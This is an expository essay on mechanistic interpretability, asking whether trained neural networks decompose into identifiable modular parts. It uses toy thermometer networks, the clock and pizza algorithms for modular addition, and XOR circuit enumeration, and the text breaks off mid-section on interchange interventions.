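# Whether trained neural networks can be decomposed into identifiable, modular mechanisms

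## The question: parts, unique explanations and selection among variants

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program starts with random values for these numbers and changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained function may be able to translate a sentence or tell a dog from a cat, but its parameters are a long list of numbers with no explanation of what each one does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

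Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained neural networks by dividing them into parts, working out what each part does, and testing the answer. It assumes that there are parts to find. Another kind of explanation treats training as a filter, without examining the network's internals. The trained network is one that passed, out of all the networks its parameters could have described. These two kinds of explanation sometimes conflict, but they can also seem to conflict when they don't.

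### A network with six weights

Suppose two thermometers give readings *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and a network has to output the gap between them, whichever is higher. Two inner units are enough. Each one multiplies the readings by its weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- output = h₁ + h₂

The parameters are the six multipliers: 1 and −1 for the first unit, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output. Many networks also have added constants, which count as parameters too. For readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the units take the values 0.7 and 0, which are called activations. Activations depend on the input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The two units form a layer, and larger networks stack many layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input.

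Gradient descent is the usual way of finding the parameters. Suppose every parameter is already correct except the weight from h₁ to the output, which is 0.8. On the readings above, the network outputs 0.56 when it should output 0.7, a squared error of 0.0196. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.56 − 0.7) × 0.7 = −0.196, so increasing the weight reduces the error. Gradient descent raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, here a tenth, to 0.8196. It adjusts all the weights at once in this way and repeats the process over many examples.

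A person came up with the description of h₁ as "the unit for when the first thermometer is higher" by looking at the formulas, and the training procedure does not record it. The file holds 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and the function would be the same with the two units in the other order, or with the first unit's incoming weights doubled and its outgoing weight halved. With six numbers, a person can still see how the network works. With billions, researchers face what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes as a paradox: they know every weight exactly and can change any of them, but they still do not understand the system.

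Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final state is the sum of the starting vectors and every layer's output. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores how relevant the other tokens are to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. A multilayer perceptron, a much larger version of the thermometer network, then transforms each token's vector separately.

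Because the components' outputs are added, one can write the final state as a sum with a term for each component. But each term depends on what earlier components added, so the sum alone doesn't divide the network into parts that anyone can study in isolation.

### Three questions and a lock

A locksmith makes locks with five pins, cuts each pin at random to one of four lengths, and keeps only the locks that a certain key opens. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so he keeps about one lock in a thousand. Two explanations of why a kept lock opens with this key are both true. One is about the population of locks he made, from which he threw away those the key didn't open. The other is about this particular lock, in which the key lifts all five pins to the line where the cylinder can turn.

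There are three questions to ask about a lock or a trained network: does it have parts, does the evidence identify a single set of parts, and does selection explain how it came about? Answering yes to one does not settle the others. The lock has pins, but a locksmith could have made the same pins without selection by cutting them to fit the key. Selection does explain the lock on the bench, but a lock with ten pins of two possible lengths passes at the same rate, since 2¹⁰ is also 1,024, so we can't infer the parts from the rate alone. Someone who could try keys but not open the case could not distinguish the five-pin lock from one with a sixth pin so short that every key clears it.

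### What counts as a part

The classic definition comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building with perfect outer insulation, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach about the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed together, the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small ε.

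Simon called a system of this kind nearly decomposable. Over short periods each block behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it affects them only through its aggregate state, so one thermometer per room is enough. How many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be, but Simon noted that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems would meet the condition.

Simon nevertheless expected to find it throughout nature, because of how selection acts on things built from parts. He described two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand pieces. One has to start again from loose pieces whenever the telephone interrupts him, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred each time a piece is added, Simon estimated, the first man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. He concluded that complex things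 made from stable intermediate forms are the ones that "have the time to evolve".

This may not carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a complete network and keeps its progress when it stops, rather than assembling loose pieces that would fall apart. Simon also worried that complex systems without such blocks might largely escape human understanding, in which case the world would look decomposable partly because people notice the decomposable parts. He thought evolution was at least half of the answer and left the rest open.

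A second criterion comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argues in *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) that the parts of a mechanism must be independently changeable, meaning that it should be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. His example is a block sliding down a slope under gravity and friction. Greasing the slope changes the friction but not the pull of gravity. If changing one supposed component automatically changes another, Woodward takes that as a sign that the proposed division is wrong.

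The thermometer network seems to pass Woodward's criterion. Raising the weight from h₁ to the output from 1 to 3 triples the reported gap whenever the first thermometer is higher and leaves the output correct otherwise. But the same layer can also be divided into the signed difference between the readings, *d* = h₁ − h₂, and the size of that difference, *s* = h₁ + h₂. This pair carries the same information as h₁ and h₂, and it is also sensible to say that the network computes a signed difference and its size, then outputs the size. Changing one unit alone alters both *d* and *s*, which favours treating the units as the parts. A researcher who allows coordinated changes to both units, however, can alter *d* and leave *s* alone. Woodward's criterion can therefore settle which pair are the parts only after someone has decided which changes are allowed.

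Another reason to favour the units here is that the network replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because no operation there singles out one set of axes, so there are even more ways to describe it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now share, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. It leaves out Woodward's requirement that the parts be modular, to allow for degrees of near-decomposability. A network could therefore have a mechanism in the minimal sense without being fully separable into modular parts. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward agrees with John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, that mechanistic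 explanation has limits in biology.

Modularity can be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. It is functionally modular if different groups of units or parameters do different things, so that one group can change without disturbing the rest. In the thermometer network, both units take both inputs and feed the same output, so the wiring doesn't separate them, but they do completely different jobs. Averaging the outputs of two unconnected copies of this network gives the opposite case, with two structural modules that each do the whole job. Connections are therefore useful for deciding where to look for parts, but not sufficient for determining what those parts do.

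### Why single neurons are often poor candidates

Designers build networks from units (also called neurons), attention heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues argue that none of these is a natural way to divide a network. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. Layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over several of them.

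The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by letting these directions overlap.

Two units could represent three features if each feature is assigned an arrow of length one from the centre of a flat page, with the arrows 120 degrees apart and the units' activations serving as horizontal and vertical coordinates. Setting the activations to the tip of arrow A represents feature A. Measuring how far the activations extend along each arrow then gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so replacing negative values with zero leaves only A. When A and B occur together, however, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as features are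 sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one time. It also makes individual units hard to interpret. If arrow A lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal unit takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for either B or C, so it doesn't correspond to any single feature.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemanticity can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. Failure to find a clear function for single neurons still seems to be weak evidence against a network having identifiable parts, because the parts may be directions, or groups of parameters, that do not line up with any single neuron.

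### Ablation and faithfulness

To test whether a supposed part matters, researchers remove or neutralise it and see what happens to the output, a procedure known as ablation. In the version that Barez and colleagues set out, one picks a set of components *S*, replaces their activations with reference values, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares some measure of performance *M* before and after:

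effect of *S* = *M*(original network) − *M*(network with *S* replaced)

If performance collapses, *S* was necessary for the behaviour. The opposite experiment replaces everything outside *S*, and if the behaviour survives, *S* was sufficient. In the thermometer network, setting h₂ to zero leaves the output correct whenever the first thermometer is higher and makes it zero otherwise.

Now take a second network for the same task:

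- g₁ = max(0, a − b)
- g₂ = max(0, b − a + 1)
- output = 2g₁ + g₂ − 1

The second network gives the same answers as the first for all readings between 0 and 1. With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, its units are 0.7 and 0.3, and its output is 1.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.7. Ablating g₂ by setting it to zero reveals a difference between the networks. The second network's output is then wrong for nearly all readings. It is 0.4 for the readings above and −1 when they are swapped.

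How important a part looks can also depend on the reference value, for which researchers use zeros, averages, or activations from a run on an altered input. If neither thermometer tends to be the higher one, the average of g₂ is 1, and using that average instead of zero gives 1.4 and 0. Removing a part may also change very little if a second route can produce the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues name such redundant pathways as one reason why a circuit (a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour) is rarely both necessary and sufficient in the strict sense.

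Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers often call a circuit faithful when it passes both the necessity and the sufficiency test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness, but they also want explanatory faithfulness. This is the degree to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. The explanation "One unit for each direction of the gap, then add" is behaviourally faithful to both thermometer networks but describes the internal steps of only the first.

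Their definition assumes there is a single correct account for explanations to match, and the *d* and *s* example already makes that assumption look less straightforward. The property in doubt is identifiability, which means that exactly one explanation meets the accepted criteria. Researchers who enumerated every explanation of some very small networks found many that passed the same tests.

### The filtering account

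The filtering account starts from a population instead of a single network. Imagine every possible setting of the parameters, together with some rule for drawing settings at random. Nearly all of them fail on the training examples. Keep the ones that fit. The account is about these survivors: what fraction of the draws they make up, and how they behave on examples that played no role in the test. For any behaviour *B* on new examples,

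P(*B*, given a fit) = P(*B* and a fit) / P(a fit)

If nearly all the networks that survive selection also do well on new examples, then it is unsurprising that a trained network does, because it is a typical survivor. This account is attractive because it doesn't require identifying a single unit or circuit. It covers which networks survive and how common they are, without describing their internal workings. Philosophers of biology have a much older dispute about whether explanations by natural selection work this way.

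The two thermometer networks show what the filtering account leaves out. No performance test on readings between 0 and 1 can tell them apart, but given readings of 2 and 0, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 3. Someone who has worked out how each network computes its output knows this in advance. A defender of the account could fairly reply that the relative frequency of the two kinds among the surviving networks gives the odds of seeing a 2 or a 3. But those odds don't identify which network is being examined, or predict what will happen to it if somebody ablates a unit.

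The account also doesn't literally describe gradient descent, which adjusts one setting to reduce the loss rather than drawing settings at random and discarding the failures. For ordinary training, the account is therefore a conjecture that gradient descent reaches much the same kinds of network as a random draw from the settings that survive. Whether this holds depends on the rule for drawing.

Research on why networks generalise has had little contact with the search for parts. Sharkey and colleagues list several theories of generalisation. One concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour simple functions. Another, singular learning theory, relates generalisation to the geometry of the parameter settings with low error. In January 2025 they judged that these theories had either produced no mathematical objects that interpretability researchers could easily use or had not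 been successfully linked to interpretability methods.

### What each account would have to predict

Someone who claims that a network has parts should be able to name one and predict which outputs will get worse without it and which will not. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing the part with the effect of removing random sets of components of the same size. If removing the random sets harms the same behaviour as much, or if removing the named part harms everything the network does equally, the result is evidence against the claim.

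If a network has only one correct set of parts, then different methods, or one method started from different random seeds, should find matching parts. Two incompatible explanations that both pass every accepted test are enough to refute this uniqueness claim, at least for those tests. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence for the claim than such a pair is against it, because methods can share a bias.

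The natural experiment for testing the filtering account is guess and check. It involves drawing parameters at random, keeping only the settings that fit the training data, and comparing them on new examples with networks trained by gradient descent. If the two groups do about equally well, the details of gradient descent are not needed to explain why trained networks generalise. If the trained networks do clearly better, filtering by performance on the training data is not the whole explanation. A more ambitious version of the account holds that a trained network has no separable parts at all. It predicts that ablating any set of components will be no more selective than ablating a random set of the same size. Equal performance in the guess-and-check experiment would not establish this version.

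## A transformer that learned modular addition

A small transformer that learned modular addition clearly has separable parts. Researchers have worked out how it does the addition in more detail than for almost any other trained network. They have also trained many other networks on the same task, so it is possible to check whether the same parts appear each time.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, and mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 mod 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers mod 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and a multilayer perceptron of 512 units. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number reaches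 the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes just after 4. The network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

After about 1,400 epochs (passes over the training examples), the network had memorised the examples, but it still did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

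### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Here a wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles as the input runs from 0 to 113, and there are 56 frequencies. After training, only six frequencies had any appreciable size in the embedding, the table that gives each number its starting vector. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

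For a modulus *p* and a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The algorithm then has three steps:

- The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
- The attention heads and the perceptron combine the two points into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
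- The output weights score each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).

The network sums these scores over its frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* equals *a* + *b* mod *p*.

With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, one can do the sum 5 + 4 by hand. Each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The second step gives

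- cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223
- sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

This is the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. The third step compares it with the point for every candidate:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

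The highest score goes to 2, which is right, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7.

The second step multiplies a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information from each token by a proportion that itself depends on the tokens. Two of the four heads multiply waves of a single frequency in this way. The other two seem only to make the embeddings larger.

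With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong answer gets about 1.4.

### What removing frequencies does

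A sum of five cosines of this form explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 units in the perceptron, 433 each depend mostly on one frequency. The output weights also keep the frequencies separate. For example, the 44 units assigned to frequency 14 contribute almost only waves of that frequency to the scores. The network therefore divides into one part for each key frequency, and each part runs from the embedding to the output.

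Nanda and colleagues tested these parts by ablation. They measured the loss, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so they were slightly harmful noise. The researchers also removed from the perceptron's activations the ten directions that the output weights read, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss. The named parts are thus necessary and close to sufficient, with the other frequencies serving as a control.

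Removing waves from the scores shows which waves make up the answer, but reveals less about how the network produced them. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the formulas fitted to them is a better test of the middle step, and it raised the loss by only 3%.

### From memorising to adding

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they used two measures to look for them at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing.

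Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training data and did not use the key frequencies it would later rely on. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on those frequencies even though its loss on new pairs stayed flat. The mechanism for addition was therefore already in place when, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

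Weight decay seems to drive grokking. It shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which favours the circular algorithm because memorised answers need larger weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks never grokked. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, they generalised at once. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar course in simpler two-layer networks, which memorise first, before weight decay prunes the leftover noise.

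This matters for the filtering account because a filter that kept every parameter setting with perfect training accuracy would have kept both the memorising network from epoch 1,400 and the adding network from epoch 14,000. A defender of the account can build the preference for small weights into the rule for drawing the settings, but that rule then provides much of the explanation.

### Clocks and pizzas

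Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seeds. All four used the same algorithm but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. As before, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above the level of giving every answer equal probability, and removing all the others lowered it. Some of the variation between runs is only a matter of labels. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant mod 113 turns any frequency into any other and leaves the task the same, but it cannot change how many frequencies a network uses.

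Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they trained transformers to add mod 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. They then trained a version of the transformer with constant attention, in which every token gets the same weight whatever the input, so the heads cannot multiply. It still learned to add, using a procedure they called the "pizza".

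The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points. For 5 and 4 mod 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 231.4 degrees, halfway between the angles of the two points. The average for 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines are the pizza's slices.

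To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values. If the average is (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is −0.14 and (|*x*+*y*| − |*x*−*y*|)/√2 is 0.79. The point with these coordinates lies at about 100 degrees, close to the 102.9 degrees of the answer 2. Two units like those in the thermometer network can compute an absolute value, so the network doesn't need to multiply its inputs.

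The two algorithms give different scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza formula gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their average falls near the centre. A little noise could then change the answer to 6 + 3.

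Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting the embedding down to one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, that network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. Knowing the algorithm therefore lets someone predict which sums a network will get wrong when circles are removed, even though both full networks get every sum right.

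Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. The transition came at a higher share in wider networks. Some networks may be hybrids, with clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others.

Many of their networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met the criterion for circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others included networks with perfect accuracy whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who found that every network they trained with weight decay that generalised used some variant of the clock. The criterion may be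 part of the reason, because it uses the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, and these can be mixtures of two circles when the circles are about the same size. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that such directions only loosely match the circles that a Fourier transform reveals. The share of networks that use circles could therefore be higher than 34%, but the clock and the pizza may still not cover all the solutions.

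### One algorithm behind the variants

Universality is the tendency of different networks, trained on the same or related tasks, to end up with similar mechanisms. In their study of it, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda generalised the clock to the operations of other mathematical groups, such as combining two shuffles of a list. In their algorithm, each shuffle corresponds to a linear transformation, as each number corresponds to a rotation in the clock, and the network composes the transformations. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and reached an incompatible explanation, an algorithm based on sorting the shuffles into classes called cosets.

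McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that one abstract algorithm covers the clock, the pizza and the cosets. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder narrows the number down to a list called a coset. A remainder of 3 on division by 7 gives 3, 10, 17 and so on, a remainder of 10 on division by 13 gives 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

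A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors except 1, so McCracken and colleagues propose approximate cosets. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle. A unit that responds most strongly to the answer *c* responds almost as strongly to *c* + 8 and *c* − 8, and less to *c* + 16 and *c* − 16. This set of nearby numbers is an approximate coset. At another frequency, *c* has different neighbours, and the right answer is the number that gets a strong response at every frequency.

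They also proved a bound on how many frequencies this takes, assuming that each unit follows a perfect wave. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores less than 90% of the right answer's score. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with their original settings had three to five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as the bound suggests. They could also replace units with fitted waves and keep the networks' accuracy, though the later layers of deeper transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer.

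Two networks can share this abstract algorithm and still fail in different ways. When only one circle is left, a pizza network's accuracy depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, but a clock network's doesn't. Approximate cosets alone don't predict this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar proposal, based on the fact that a pair of angles describes a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and adding the angles gives a point on a circle. It hypothesizes that clocks, pizzas and plain perceptrons all compute this map from torus to circle, but through different intermediate steps. Any network that places both inputs on circles and gets the sums right has to compute something like this map, so mechanisms can differ mostly in their intermediate steps. Whether one explanation covers all these networks therefore depends on how much detail it has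 to include.

### Which frequencies survive

Ding and colleagues asked why a network ends up with some frequencies and not others. They used a perceptron with two hidden layers instead of a transformer. Its embedding starts random, so every frequency is present with roughly similar strength. During training, three to five frequencies grow into clean circles, and the rest shrink to almost nothing. They compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, where a larger embedding provides more resources and weight decay keeps them scarce. Larger embeddings did leave more surviving frequencies. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

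Frequencies that start out strong are more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other weights and the training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. An intervention suggests that initial strength affects survival. When they amplified a frequency in the initial embedding well above the rest, it almost always survived, and when they weakened it well below the average, it rarely did.

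How fast a frequency's strength changes in the first few training steps also matters. A simple classifier that used initial strength and early growth separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. This may be no better than always predicting that a frequency won't survive, which is right 83% to 90% of the time if three to five of the 29 frequencies for a modulus of 59 survive. Unless the classifier's sample was balanced, the intervention is much better evidence.

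Ding and colleagues also fitted an equation to the course of the competition:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the strength of frequency *i*, and αᵢⱼ is the positive or negative effect of frequency *j* on the growth of frequency *i*. The equation reproduces the rise and fall of the frequencies quite well, and it helps to explain why frequency 14 might survive and frequency 15 might not. But it contains no angles, sums or answers, and an equation of this form could equally describe competing species. Explaining how the surviving frequencies add 5 and 4 requires the trigonometry.

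The comparison with natural selection is loose, since frequencies do not reproduce. They also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues isolated one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

He and colleagues studied competition on a smaller scale, inside single units. They trained a two-layer network with 512 units to add numbers modulo 23, and each unit ended up with a single frequency. In a simplified version of the network, they proved that the winning frequency is the one with a large initial magnitude and a small initial mismatch between the phases of its input and output waves. A wave's phase is how far it is shifted along. Under gradient descent, the winning frequency grows exponentially faster than its rivals, so the random initialization largely determines which frequency each unit will have.

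In the same network, He and colleagues explain how the winners add. Take a unit that squares its input, as in their mathematical analysis. If its input weights follow a wave with phase φ, then for inputs *a* and *b* it computes

(cos(*wa*+φ) + cos(*wb*+φ))² = 2cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (1 + cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)+2φ))

The square contains the wave in *a* + *b* that the task requires, with its phase doubled to 2φ. The trained output weights follow a wave with the same phase. Each unit alone still gives a noisy signal that depends on φ. When many units share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the terms that depend on φ cancel, leaving a signal proportional to cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). He and colleagues compare this to majority voting. The cancellation depends on how the phases are distributed across units, so it can't be worked out just from knowing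 which frequency won in each unit.

All 11 possible frequencies appeared somewhere in their network, whereas only a few survived in the networks of Ding and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues likewise found that perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the frequencies, and that adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a few, but they do not know why.

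It is also not fully clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that ablations show that the waves matter in a trained network but don't explain why gradient descent finds them, and that an earlier analysis assumed waves were the right description. The paper tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training examples, using the largest terms in the gradient.

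### How far one small task can be generalised

These experiments show that gradient descent can produce a network with parts that someone can name, remove and replace with formulas, but how often it does so is less clear. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that a single circuit solves their task, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder ones. Even on this task, the training method affected how neat the result was. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, some networks still generalised, but their embeddings were no longer concentrated on a few frequencies.

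The regularity of the task probably explains much of the network's clean structure. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned that order and grouping don't matter in addition will arrange its embeddings along a closed curve. The argument starts from a number line whose ends are already joined, so it assumes part of its conclusion. But if it is broadly right, there is less reason to expect such clean geometry in tasks that lack comparable symmetries, which include most of what a language model does.

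Researchers were also helped by knowing the relevant trigonometry before they analyzed the network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other modular operations and found exact analysis harder, since not all of them have a known algorithm to compare the network with. It also found that a good sign of progress for addition was that a few frequencies came to dominate, while for multiplication a better sign was that the waves became mostly sines or mostly cosines.

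## XOR networks in which every explanation can be counted

Nanda and colleagues did not count the other explanations of the modular addition network that would have passed their tests, and nobody could list all the candidates for a network of that size. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

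Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can build it from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

The first thermometer network computes XOR if each reading is 0 or 1, since the gap is then 1 when the readings differ and 0 otherwise. Unit h₁ is 1 only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and h₂ is 1 only when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

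### Two ways to search

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues run each candidate circuit as if it were a complete network, with all the other neurons and connections removed, and measure its circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

A circuit is perfect if its error is zero. Without h₂, the thermometer network is wrong only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its error is 1/4.

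To interpret a perfect circuit, they choose a cutoff for each neuron, count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and look for a logic gate that gives the same values. The mapping from activations to gates must be consistent, meaning that running the network up to a neuron and then applying that neuron's cutoff gives the same result as applying the cutoffs to the neurons before it and then computing the gate.

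The second thermometer network shows how this can fail. Its unit g₂ = max(0, *b* − *a* + 1) is 0 for the input (1, 0), 1 when the inputs are equal, and 2 for (0, 1). With a cutoff of 0.5, each unit has the same gate value for (0, 0) as for (0, 1), but the network outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). No final gate can give different outputs for the same gate values, so the mapping is inconsistent. A cutoff of 1.5 turns g₂ into "*b* without *a*" and makes the mapping consistent. Even then, the final gate could be either OR or XOR, because these differ only when both of their inputs are 1, and "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*" are never true together.

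The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network's activations. Researchers test a proposed location for a variable with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of the proposed neuron. Then they run the network on another input, the base, while forcing that neuron to take the recorded value. They swap the corresponding variable in the algorithm the same way and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base-source pairs for which the outputs match.

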